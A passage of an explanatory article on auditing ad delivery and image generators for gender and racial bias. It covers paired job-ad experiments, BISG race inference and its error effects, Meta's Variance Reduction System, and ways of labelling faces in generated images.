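A platform could still defend showing a logging job ad mostly to men by saying that more men are qualified for the job. US law lets employers prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) therefore paired ads for the same job at two employers, one of which had, or was likely to have, far more female staff.

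| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% across car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellery shops) |

Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is also qualified to deliver groceries, so if a platform shows the Instacart ad to relatively more women, qualifications can't be the reason. Each of the three pairs of ads ran three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, all nine runs showed a statistically significant gap in the expected direction. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs showed a significant gap, and it was in the opposite direction.

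These ads asked the platforms to find people likely to apply. When Imana and colleagues instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained statistically significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore explains only part of the skew.

The LinkedIn results are less reliable than the other platform's, because LinkedIn reports the county where an ad appeared but not the viewer's gender. To infer gender from location, Imana and colleagues adapted the voter-register method, targeting only men in half of North Carolina's counties and only women in the other half. But LinkedIn withholds the location when two or fewer people in a county see an ad, so the viewer's gender was unknown for between 31% and 44% of impressions (single showings of an ad).

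Their figures for one run show how much this matters. LinkedIn showed the Domino's ad 806 times and gave a usable county for 474 of these impressions, of which 233 went to women (49.2%). It showed the Instacart ad 757 times and gave a county for 426, of which 232 went to women (54.5%). The researchers tested such gaps with a z-score, which compares the gap with the variation expected by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

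Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of women, p is the share in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant. The gap of 5.3 percentage points gives 1.59, so it is not significant. If the hidden impressions had split the same way as the visible ones, the same gap would have given 2.10, which is significant. The test also treats every impression as independent, but one person may see an ad several times, and only LinkedIn could check this. The LinkedIn results are better evidence against a large skew than against a small one.

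### Colleges with different histories

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024), by the same team, applies the paired design to race. Black students make up 25% of the student body at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones, and critics accuse for-profit colleges of targeting racial minorities. The researchers tested whether Meta's software would repeat this pattern for an advertiser who targeted everyone equally.

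They paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All six offered online, part-time degrees and accepted roughly half or more of their applicants. Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, was paired with Colorado State University, where 7% are. The other pairs were American InterContinental University (29%) with Fort Hays State University (2%), and Monroe College (42%) with Arizona State University (7%). They inferred viewers' race from regions, as Ali and colleagues had done.

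With neutral pictures, Meta showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black users than it did the public colleges' ads, and the difference was significant for two of the three pairs. The difference grew with the kind of pictures the colleges use themselves. The researchers also advertised three colleges whose enrolment or marketing practices had drawn legal scrutiny, and Meta again showed these ads to relatively more Black users than it did the public colleges' ads.

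These pairs are less closely matched than two delivery jobs. A Black user may know Strayer's name, or have relatives who studied there, and so find its ad more relevant. Imana and colleagues reduced this risk by avoiding elite colleges and targeting people in states unconnected with the colleges, but they couldn't remove it. They argue that it matters less under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which the platform has to justify a difference in outcomes whatever its cause.

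### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Only a few American states include race in their public voter registers. Elsewhere, auditors often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines data on how people with a given surname identify racially and where each racial group lives.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability when new information arrives. Here the starting point is the probability of each race given the surname, and the new information is the address:

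P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race, surname) ÷ P(place | surname)

The vertical bar means "given". Nobody publishes the middle term, the chance that a person of a certain race and surname lives in a certain place. BISG therefore assumes that people of the same race are equally likely to live in a given place whatever their surname, so P(place | race, surname) becomes P(place | race), which the census provides. The last term only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so an auditor can multiply the first two terms for each race and divide each product by the sum of the products.

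The example below uses Teresa Santos from the first section, who is half Filipino. Its numbers are invented, and it has only four groups to keep the calculation short. As Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) explain in *De-Biasing the Bias*, BISG normally uses six: Hispanic, white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial.

| Group | Share of people named Santos | Members of the group living in Teresa's neighbourhood, per 100,000 | Product | Probability |
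|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.75 | 2 | 1.50 | 51% |
| White | 0.08 | 10 | 0.80 | 27% |
| Asian | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 | 21% |
| Black | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.92 | 100% |

The third column shows what share of each group lives in the neighbourhood. Using the neighbourhood's racial composition instead would count group size twice, because the surname figures already reflect that some groups are larger than others.

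Based on her surname alone, Teresa has an estimated 75% probability of being Hispanic, and adding her address lowers this to 51%. An auditor who assigns everyone their most likely label would record her as Hispanic, although she identifies as Asian. If she moved somewhere with twice as many Asian residents but otherwise the same, her probability of being Hispanic would fall to 43%, and no group would reach 50%.

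Auditors can avoid choosing a label by using the probabilities as weights, so that Teresa counts as 0.51 of a Hispanic person, 0.27 of a white person and so on. Wastvedt and colleagues generally prefer this method because it preserves more information, but it still depends on the assumption behind the probabilities. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) call that assumption strong and often implausible, partly because relatives with the same surname often live near one another. If many Filipino families named Santos live near Teresa, BISG will underestimate her chance of being Asian.

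### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose a lender approves 30% of group A and 20% of group B, a true gap of 10 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know people's groups has to infer them, and 80% of the people labelled A and 90% of those labelled B actually belong to those groups. These shares are the labels' positive predictive values, or PPVs.

If the errors have nothing to do with who gets a loan, the people wrongly labelled A have group B's approval rate, and the reverse. The auditor therefore finds:

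- Labelled A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%
- Labelled B: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%

The measured gap is 7 points. Subtracting the second line from the first, with symbols in place of the numbers, gives a general formula:

observed gap = true gap × (PPV_A + PPV_B − 1)

In the example the multiplier is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. With perfect labels it would be 1. If half of each group's labels were wrong, it would be 0 and the gap would disappear. An auditor who knows the PPVs can divide the measured gap of 7 by 0.7 to recover the true gap, but this doesn't restore the lost precision. Detecting a gap 0.7 times as large with the same confidence takes about twice as many people.

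Auditors also can't simply borrow PPVs from another study, because PPVs depend on each group's share of the audience. Suppose a method correctly labels 80% of Black users and wrongly labels 5% of white users as Black. In an audience of 1,000 Black and 1,000 white users, the PPV is 94% for the Black label and 83% for the white label, and the auditor measures 77% of the true gap. In an audience of 200 Black and 1,800 white users, the same method has PPVs of 64% and 98%, and the auditor measures 62% of the true gap.

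Ad audits compare the make-up of two audiences instead of two groups' approval rates, but wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose one ad's audience is 55% Black and another's is 45% Black, and the audit labels 80% of Black users and 10% of white users as Black. The measured Black shares are 48.5% and 41.5%, so the gap again falls from 10 points to 7.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, show that errors in inferred race can make an auditor miss real skew, especially when the sample or the skew is small, and both are common in ad audits. They measure the error rates on people whose race is known, then adjust the results for the errors expected among the people who saw the ads. They tested this correction on simulated ads because nobody outside the platform can set the true skew of a real one. If it works as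 well on real ads, auditors could study race in states whose voter registers don't record it.

### When the errors are related to the outcome

The formula works only if the mislabelled people are typical of their true group. BISG often breaks this condition because it uses addresses, which are related to income, credit and much else.

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives loan applications from 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people. It approves 70% of the white applicants. Half of the Black applicants live in poorer, mostly Black neighbourhoods, and the lender approves 50% of them. The other half live in richer, mostly white neighbourhoods, and it approves 70% of them. The overall approval rate for Black applicants is therefore 60%, so the true gap is 10 percentage points.

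Now suppose BISG correctly labels the first half as Black but labels the second half as white. The approval rate is 50% among those labelled Black and 70% among those labelled white, so the auditor measures a gap of 20 points, twice the true gap. The formula predicts a measured gap of 6.7 points, because the PPVs are 1 and 0.67. An auditor who used it to correct for shrinkage would report a gap of 30 points.

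Xin and colleagues examined this problem in car insurance, using a North Carolina dataset that combines voters' self-reported race with the average premiums in their postal areas. They studied regressions, which estimate the gap between groups after accounting for other differences. When inferred race replaces true race in a regression, each group's estimate becomes a mixture of the true values for several groups. This tends to pull the estimates towards the majority group, even if most labels are correct. But they also found that BISG's errors varied with an area's racial composition and wealth, and were still related to prices after adjusting for other factors, so the estimated gaps could be either too small or too large.

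*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared inferred race with the race Uber users reported for themselves. According to Imana and colleagues, the inferred labels understated some racial gaps and overstated others, but could still help show which group was worse off.

American regulators used BISG in a series of cases against car lenders, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013. They had little alternative, because lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race outside mortgages, but critics questioned whether estimates could support such large penalties. A sensible compromise is to report a range. Wastvedt and colleagues propose that auditors assume different levels of error among people with different outcomes and calculate the gap under each assumption. If the same group is worse off under every plausible assumption, the auditor can be fairly confident about the direction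 of the gap, though not necessarily its size.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

After the ad delivery audits, the US Department of Justice sued Meta, and in 2022 the company agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. In January 2023 it introduced the resulting Variance Reduction System, which also uses inferred race. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads later that year.

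The system compares two sets of shares. The eligible ratio is each group's share of all the ads that the target audience saw on Meta's platforms over the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is each group's share of the impressions of one particular ad. The "variance", which isn't the usual statistical variance, is half the sum of the differences between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

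If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to change who sees the ad.

The settlement required 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions to have a gender variance of 10% or less, but only 81% to meet the same limit for race. Meta takes gender from users' profiles. It estimates race with BISG, using a 50% threshold, and sorts users into African American, Hispanic, white and "other". Wrong race labels could make the race target easier to meet. If they shrink measured differences to 0.7 of their true size, as in the earlier example, a true variance of 14% would be measured as 9.8% and pass.

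In 2025, Imana and colleagues carried out the first independent test of the system. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on. Because Meta requires advertisers to label all real housing ads, they instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Half the pairs measured race and half measured gender. They took race from the North Carolina voter register instead of inferring it with BISG.

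The system worked by its own measure. Racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the system, but with it was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance had less room to improve, since it was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs even without the system. One weakness is that the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios and had to estimate them by averaging the audiences of the ads that had the system switched on, so those ads were bound to look fairly close to the target. But a separate check supports the estimated Black share of 42%, since Black users made up about 43% of the accounts that Meta had matched to the target lists.

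The system's extension to job and credit ads appears much less effective. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% Black when the ad was labelled as a housing ad, and 55–60% Black when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. Meta had said it used the same framework for all three, but the settlement's targets applied only to housing.

The system made delivery more equal, but it also reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad, so the system narrowed the gap without helping the group that had been getting less.

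The settlement allowed this because it counted impressions rather than people. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no gender variance if the eligible ratio were 50%. The settlement also gave equal weight to every ad above the minimum size. Using a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that 79% of impressions would fall outside the system if Meta exempted the largest 19% of ads, which the race target would permit. They claim only that the rules allowed Meta to do this, not that it did.

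They also tried a simpler method, splitting a $20 budget equally between Black women, Black men, white women and white men and running a separate ad for each. This reached more people in every racial and gender group than Meta's system did for the same money. Advertisers can't use this method for housing, job or credit ads because platforms forbid targeting those ads by demographic group, but Meta could do it for them.

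### Users without a gender label

Few Facebook users lack a gender label, but many more Google users do, because people often search without logging in. Google infers gender from settings and browsing behaviour and sorts users into male, female and unknown. Most ad delivery audits leave out the unknown group. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, warn that these users aren't a random sample. Poor people may be overrepresented because they leave fewer traces online, and non-binary people may be overrepresented too.

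Suppose an ad has 1,000 impressions, of which 385 go to men, 315 to women and 300 to users of unknown gender. Men receive 55% of the impressions with a gender label, but their true share of all impressions could be anywhere from 38.5%, if all the unknown users were women, to 68.5%, if they were all men.

Corpus and Koenecke worked with an American state agency that advertised help for people starting businesses and wanted to reach women and men equally. Over 31 weeks in 2024, men made up 55.0% of the labelled audience for a campaign designed to maximize clicks. A similar campaign that aimed for further activity on the agency's website showed no consistent skew. To correct the first campaign's skew, the researchers split its budget by gender. Google doesn't let advertisers target users of unknown gender on their own, so the researchers grouped these users with men in some ads and with women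 in others.

The effect on who saw the ads was slight. When the split included unknown users, men made up 54.7% of the labelled audience (99% confidence interval: 53.3% to 56.1%). The interval includes the original 55.0%, so the change could be due to chance. Excluding unknown users lowered the men's share further, to 52.2%, but made the ads more expensive and kept them from reaching anyone without a label. Corpus and Koenecke describe the split with unknown users as a useful middle ground, though its advantage in cost and coverage is clearer than its effect on the gender gap.

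They also simulated the missing labels, assuming in turn that unknown users were half men, had the same mix as labelled users, or were 58% men. Under most of these assumptions, the split campaign still came closer to equality than the original. But every simulation assigned unknown users to one of two genders, so none could show how the ads reached non-binary people.

### The Dutch decision on job ads

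European regulators have also acted on audits of this kind. The campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show gender-neutral ads it had written for real vacancies on the job site Indeed. Facebook showed the ads for mechanics and electricians mostly to men, and those for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women. The group got similar results in the Netherlands and France, and complaints followed in both countries.

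In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality watchdog, ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had used an advertising algorithm with a discriminatory effect and had failed in its duty of care towards Dutch users. In Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, said the case was the first in which a large technology company had to answer under a European country's equal treatment law. The French equality watchdog also found Meta's algorithms unlawfully discriminatory in late 2025 and gave the company three months to fix the problem.

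Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. According to Bannor, the company acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used gender, along with age, interests and location, to decide who saw which ads. Platforms defend this kind of selection by saying that advertisers want to reach the people most likely to click. Bannor answered that fitting a profile doesn't show whether someone is suitable or qualified for the job.

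The test also found that some age groups saw certain ads more than others did, but the institute found no age discrimination. Bannor suspects that religion and ethnic origin also influence delivery. Meta did not comment on either, and the test could detect only differences by gender and age.

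## Image audits: groups from faces

Advertising audits can use a profile field or a voter register, but image audits usually have only the picture, so a person or a program has to assign each face to a group based on its appearance. If an AI system generated the picture, there is no real person to ask.

### From a prompt to a percentage

Audits of image search and image generators follow the same steps as Kay, Matuszek and Munson's study of occupations. Auditors collect a set number of pictures for each query or prompt, label the people shown and compare each group's share with a benchmark.

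Prompts are harder to choose when auditing image generators. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked two commercial generators for photorealistic pictures of people, using four phrases that most speakers would treat as interchangeable. Each generator produced 400 pictures per phrase, and a face classifier labelled them. The table gives the percentage labelled as men.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
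|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |

An auditor who used only the prompt "someone" would conclude that both generators favour women. Pooling all 3,200 pictures would give a figure of 38.5% men, which matches neither generator. Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an older male bias, but there is no way to test this with the study's data.

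Several phrasings are therefore better than one, if each has enough pictures. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used five phrasings for each of 20 occupations and found that results varied more between phrasings in newer versions of the generator Stable Diffusion, with the standard deviation rising from 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points. But with only 20 pictures per phrasing, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9.5 points for a job shown as 76% male, so much of the variation may be noise.

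Auditors also need to record when a system refuses to produce an image, because an audit that only counts faces would miss these refusals. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes a system that refused to draw "a person with bipolar disorder" because the request might break its content policy.

### Three ways to label a face

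Human annotators can use the whole picture and can say that they are unsure. They are also slow and expensive, and their own backgrounds affect how they label faces. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, cite research showing that how people identify themselves influences how they classify the race of others.

Face classifiers are programs trained on labelled photographs. Balestrio and *Newer Is Not Fairer* both used DeepFace, a free classifier that returns a gender, a race and an age for each face. It was trained mainly on real photographs, so its accuracy on generated faces needs checking. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one author looked at 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48 (96%), though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99%. The researchers also ran DeepFace with its face check switched off, which makes it return "man" or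 "woman" even when it finds no face.

Small error rates matter most when a group is rare. Suppose a generator draws women in 5% of its pictures of programmers, and a classifier mislabels 4% of each gender. The classifier will correctly label 4.8% of the pictures as women and mislabel another 3.8% as women, so the audit will report 8.6%. Balestrio's classifier labelled 6 of GPT Image 1.5's 1,600 faces as Asian. A classifier that mistook 1% of the white faces for Asian ones would produce more than 6 Asian labels from those errors alone.

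Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are the newest tools for labelling faces. An auditor can change the categories by rewriting the question, and can offer "unclear" as an answer. But these models learned from pictures and captions on the web, and they learned the stereotypes in them too.

Guessing gender is a particular problem in audits of occupations, because labellers may rely on the stereotype when the picture doesn't show the person's gender, as some of Kay and colleagues' annotators did with silhouetted firefighters. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* that their classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. If a labeller assumes everyone in a hard hat is a man, the audit will overcount men on building sites.

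### What agreement proves

Auditors usually defend their labels by reporting how often the labellers agree. Raw agreement can look impressive simply because most faces get the same label. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two labellers, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two annotators each label 90 of 100 faces as white and 10 as Black. If they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 82% of the faces on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

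A high kappa shows the labellers apply the same rule, so a similar team would probably get similar results, but it doesn't show that the people pictured, or viewers elsewhere, would choose those labels. All of Kay and colleagues' annotators lived in the United States. As Khan and Fu note, someone Americans see as Black may not be Black in Brazil.

Agreement between AI models proves even less, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Discarding the cases on which labellers disagree doesn't help either, because it raises the reported agreement while removing people who don't fit the categories well, such as those who look androgynous or racially ambiguous.

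Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 pictures and compared their labels with the classifier's. For race, the average kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but the people often disagreed, especially about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern. A better classifier wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because there is no settled answer to train it on.

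### Different categories, and different rules for the same category

Labels also depend on the values a dataset or classifier allows. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the longer lists of values.

| Dataset or classifier | Race categories |
|---|---|
| BFW, RFW and LAOFIW (face datasets) | Asian, Black, South Asian (or "Indian"), white |
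| DeepFace | Asian, Black, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern, white |
| FairFace (face dataset) | Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern, Southeast Asian, white |
| Girrbach and colleagues | The same seven groups as FairFace, plus "unclear" |
| Bahiru and colleagues | The same seven groups as FairFace, plus "mixed-race" and "other" |

A Moroccan man is Middle Eastern under the longer schemes but has no obvious place in the four-value one. None of the schemes lists Indigenous Americans. Gender usually has two values. Bahiru and colleagues planned a third, "other", but left it out of their dataset for lack of data.

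Khan and Fu mention a stranger grouping, in a dataset that puts people with origins in sub-Saharan Africa, India, Bangladesh and Bhutan into one category. An audit using that category could not detect that an image generator depicted Nigerians but never Indians.

Even datasets with the same racial categories can apply them differently. Khan and Fu showed this with BFW, RFW, LAOFIW and FairFace. They reduced the categories in all four datasets to Asian, Black, South Asian and white, then trained an identical classifier on each dataset. Each classifier learned its own dataset's rules for assigning race, so Khan and Fu could compare the rules by giving all four classifiers the same faces.

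| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on its own dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

To test whether the drop occurred only because the datasets contain different kinds of faces, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. In three of the four datasets, these classifiers agreed with each other more than the original four had, although each was trained on only a third as many faces. This suggests that the datasets apply different rules, though the increase in agreement was modest.

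The classifiers agreed most about faces labelled Black, with an average kappa of 0.78, and least about faces labelled white, at 0.62 (using a version of kappa for more than two labellers). Khan and Fu suspected that the agreement about Black faces reflected a narrow stereotype. They collected pictures of eight ethnic groups, two from each region associated with a category, and measured the classifiers' agreement on each group.

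| Region | More agreement | Less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian (0.89) | Ethiopian (0.58) |
| Europe | Icelandic (0.94) | Sardinian (0.49) |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean (0.96) | Filipino (0.47) |
| South Asia | Bengali (0.70) | Balochi (0.35) |

Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are large. An image generator could produce equal numbers of Asian, Black, South Asian and white people and still leave out anyone who looks Ethiopian or Filipino. An audit using one of these classifiers might not detect this, because the classifier's categories have the same gap.

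### Skin tone is not race

Some auditors measure skin tone instead, because it is a physical property of the picture. Dermatologists developed the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun, mostly in white populations, and it represents darker skin poorly. The newer Monk scale has ten tones, chosen to cover the range of human skin colours more fully.

Balestrio measured skin tone with a program that first corrected the lighting, using the brightest parts of the background as a reference for white. The program then masked the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth, found the most common colours in the remaining skin, and matched their average to the nearest colour on each scale.

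The results show why skin tone can't substitute for race. The classifier labelled nearly all the faces from both generators as white (96.9% for GPT Image 1.5 and 95.9% for Gemini), but for the prompt "a person", 71% of Gemini's faces were Fitzpatrick type III or darker, compared with 6% of GPT's. Conversely, a Black American and a Tamil may have the same skin tone but belong to different racial categories. An auditor needs to measure skin tone to study colourism, the preference for lighter skin within and between racial groups, but needs race to find out whether a generator ever draws East Asian people.

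Skin tone is also not a fully objective measure. Balestrio cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds shifted a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Make-up can shift it too. Balestrio found that women had darker measured skin than men and suggested that the generators' tendency to use blush and warm lighting might explain the difference.

The published figures point to another explanation. Gemini drew 76% of the women in the study and GPT drew 92% of the men, so comparing women with men largely means comparing Gemini with GPT. Within GPT's pictures, "someone" produced 72.5% women and "a human being" produced under 1%. If gender or make-up darkened the measurements, the average Monk tone should have been darker for "someone", but it was slightly lighter (3.42 against 3.50).

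### How 200 million people got a race label

The largest labelling project of this kind covers LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images that researchers use to train vision-language models and image generators. Girrbach and colleagues used a program to detect people in the images, discarded those who appeared too small to label reliably, and labelled the remaining 199.9 million by perceived gender and race.

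They couldn't put every picture through several large models, so they used three vision-language models to build a smaller training set for a faster classifier. For gender, they kept pictures on which the models agreed. For race, they started with countries mentioned in the captions and assigned these to racial categories, mostly by United Nations region. A picture whose caption mentioned Kenya became a candidate for "Black", and one whose caption mentioned Peru became a candidate for "Latino". They kept a picture only if all three models independently assigned it the category derived from its caption.

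Some of the assignments are surprising. Armenia, Georgia and Cyprus count as Middle Eastern, Australia and New Zealand as white, and Jamaica and Haiti as Latino. Kazakhstan and the other Central Asian countries don't appear. The researchers write that they removed Israel, moved Sudan from Middle Eastern to Black, and added the United States to Black, but their published list still has Israel and Sudan under Middle Eastern and the United States only under white. They acknowledge that such choices are subjective.

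These choices affect what the classifier learns. For example, a photograph of a Black woman captioned "market in Jamaica" is a candidate for "Latino" because of the country, but the models will probably label her "Black", so the picture is discarded. This may help explain why only 2.7% of the candidates for "Latino" were kept, compared with 33.5% for "Black". The pictures that were kept show people whose appearance led three models to choose the group their caption suggested. The classifier labelled race correctly in 87.4% of held-out pictures, but these had passed the same filter and were easier to classify than ordinary ones.

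In the finished labels, 42% of cases are men and 35% are women. About 28% are labeled white, four times the share labeled Black, the next largest group. More than half have no clear race label, so white people make up over half of those who do.

The labels also link groups to words in captions. When a caption included a crime-related word, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset, the share labelled Black was 51% higher, and the share labelled White was 22% lower. A caption about crime may describe a victim or a police officer, so these figures don't measure how often each group is shown as criminals. The Middle Eastern figure may also be partly circular, because the classifier learned that label partly from pictures whose captions named Iraq or Syria. If many of those were news photographs, it may apply the label too readily to people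 in scenes of conflict.

Audits can compare generated images with labelled training data, as well as with equal shares or the workforce. Girrbach and colleagues calculated how often women appeared in pictures with a given word in the caption, then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw the same word. Across thousands of words, the share of women in the data predicted about 64% of the variation in the share of women drawn. The remaining variation includes cases where a generator exaggerates an imbalance in its data. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but about 10% of those generated.

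### Image search studies as history

The main image search audits describe Google as it was in 2013 and around 2020, but they remain useful because they also tested how the pictures affect viewers. Kay and colleagues found that people already knew fairly accurately how many women worked in each occupation, but that search results with altered gender proportions shifted their estimates by about 7% on average. People also gave higher ratings to results that matched the stereotype of a job, so a search engine that learned from users' preferences might show more stereotyped results over time. In *An Image of Society*, the proportions of women and people of colour in the results affected whether viewers felt they would belong in an occupation.

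### What audits of image generators find

Recent audits find strong demographic defaults in image generators but differ on which groups those defaults favor. *Newer Is Not Fairer* generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, all released before 2025. Men made up 76.4% of the people shown overall and 57.6% in ten occupations historically associated with women. Women are 82% of American social workers but 22% of those drawn by two of the versions.

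The bias did not fall steadily from one version to the next.

| Version, oldest first | Men in the pictures | Average shortfall of women against the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points |

White people's share rose from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five of the most stereotyped jobs, 68.5% of the people pictured were men, compared with 84.5% for the older systems, but the test used only 100 pictures. Balestrio's results for Gemini show that a newer commercial system can lean heavily toward women.

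An audit of how a generator portrays people has to do more than count them. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compared the attractiveness of faces from 27 generators, including recent ones such as GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8. Each prompt named the group, for example "a Nigerian female doctor", so nobody had to guess it from the face. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national terms with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks.

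Nigerian faces had the lowest average score on all three automated measures, followed by Black and Ethiopian faces. The highest-scoring groups differed between measures. An audit that used only broad labels would have missed that Mexican faces scored below Hispanic or Latino faces, and Indian faces below South Asian ones.

The scoring programs may themselves be racially biased, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. On one measure, white faces scored 0.23 standard deviations above Black faces in photographs but 0.61 above them in generated pictures. The gaps on the other two measures were also larger in generated pictures. A program that always scored white faces higher by the same amount would produce equal gaps in both sets, so the image generators probably add bias of their own.

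The automated scores are still a poor substitute for people's opinions. By these scores, the attractiveness of Midjourney's faces became less unusual from version 6 to version 8, but human raters found the opposite. All 550 raters were American adults, so their judgements reflect American standards too. Seeing unusually attractive faces may also affect people's decisions. In a separate experiment, people who had seen especially attractive generated faces recommended 72.5% of real job candidates for an interview, compared with 77.4% among people who had seen ordinary photographs.

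Smith and colleagues found that researchers commonly name a target, such as equal shares or the real workforce, and measure the distance from it, but rarely say how large a gap would be acceptable. One earlier study they cite used a band of 5 percentage points around US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell within it.

Such a limit needs a large enough sample. If a generator were equally likely to draw a woman or a man, about 27% of samples of 100 pictures would still fall more than 5 points from an even split by chance. With samples of about 385 pictures, only about 5% would.

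### Comparing clusters instead of labelling people

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) audits image generators without assigning a gender or ethnicity to anyone in a picture. The researchers first used the generators to make pictures of people from prompts that named many combinations of ethnicity and gender. A model converted each picture into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar-looking pictures, and an algorithm grouped the pictures into clusters. The researchers then generated pictures of people in different occupations, using prompts that didn't name a gender or ethnicity, and placed each picture in the cluster it most resembled.

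Suppose 75 of 100 pictures of engineers fall into one cluster, and most of the original pictures in that cluster came from prompts containing "white" and "man". The auditor can report that the generator draws engineers much as it draws white men, without claiming that any particular engineer is a white man. The auditor can also see how varied an occupation's pictures are by counting the clusters they fall into. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Luccioni and colleagues covered about 150 occupations and found that the pictures were predominantly male and white.

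The method avoids forcing ambiguous faces into a category, but its clusters don't correspond to census categories, so auditors can't readily compare them with workforce statistics or tell a regulator what percentage of the engineers were women. The results also depend on the number of clusters and on the model used to measure similarity, which may group pictures by clothing or background as well as by face. Finally, someone has to describe the clusters before they mean much, and the obvious descriptions are the words from the prompts, which bring back racial and gender categories.

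The comparison pictures are also a problem because they come from the generator under test. If it draws every "Mexican man" in a sombrero, a Mexican engineer without one may land in a different cluster. The method works well for testing whether a generator draws nearly the same pictures for "engineer" and "white man", but labels are more useful for comparing its pictures with the real world.

### Does labelling faces repeat the stereotype?

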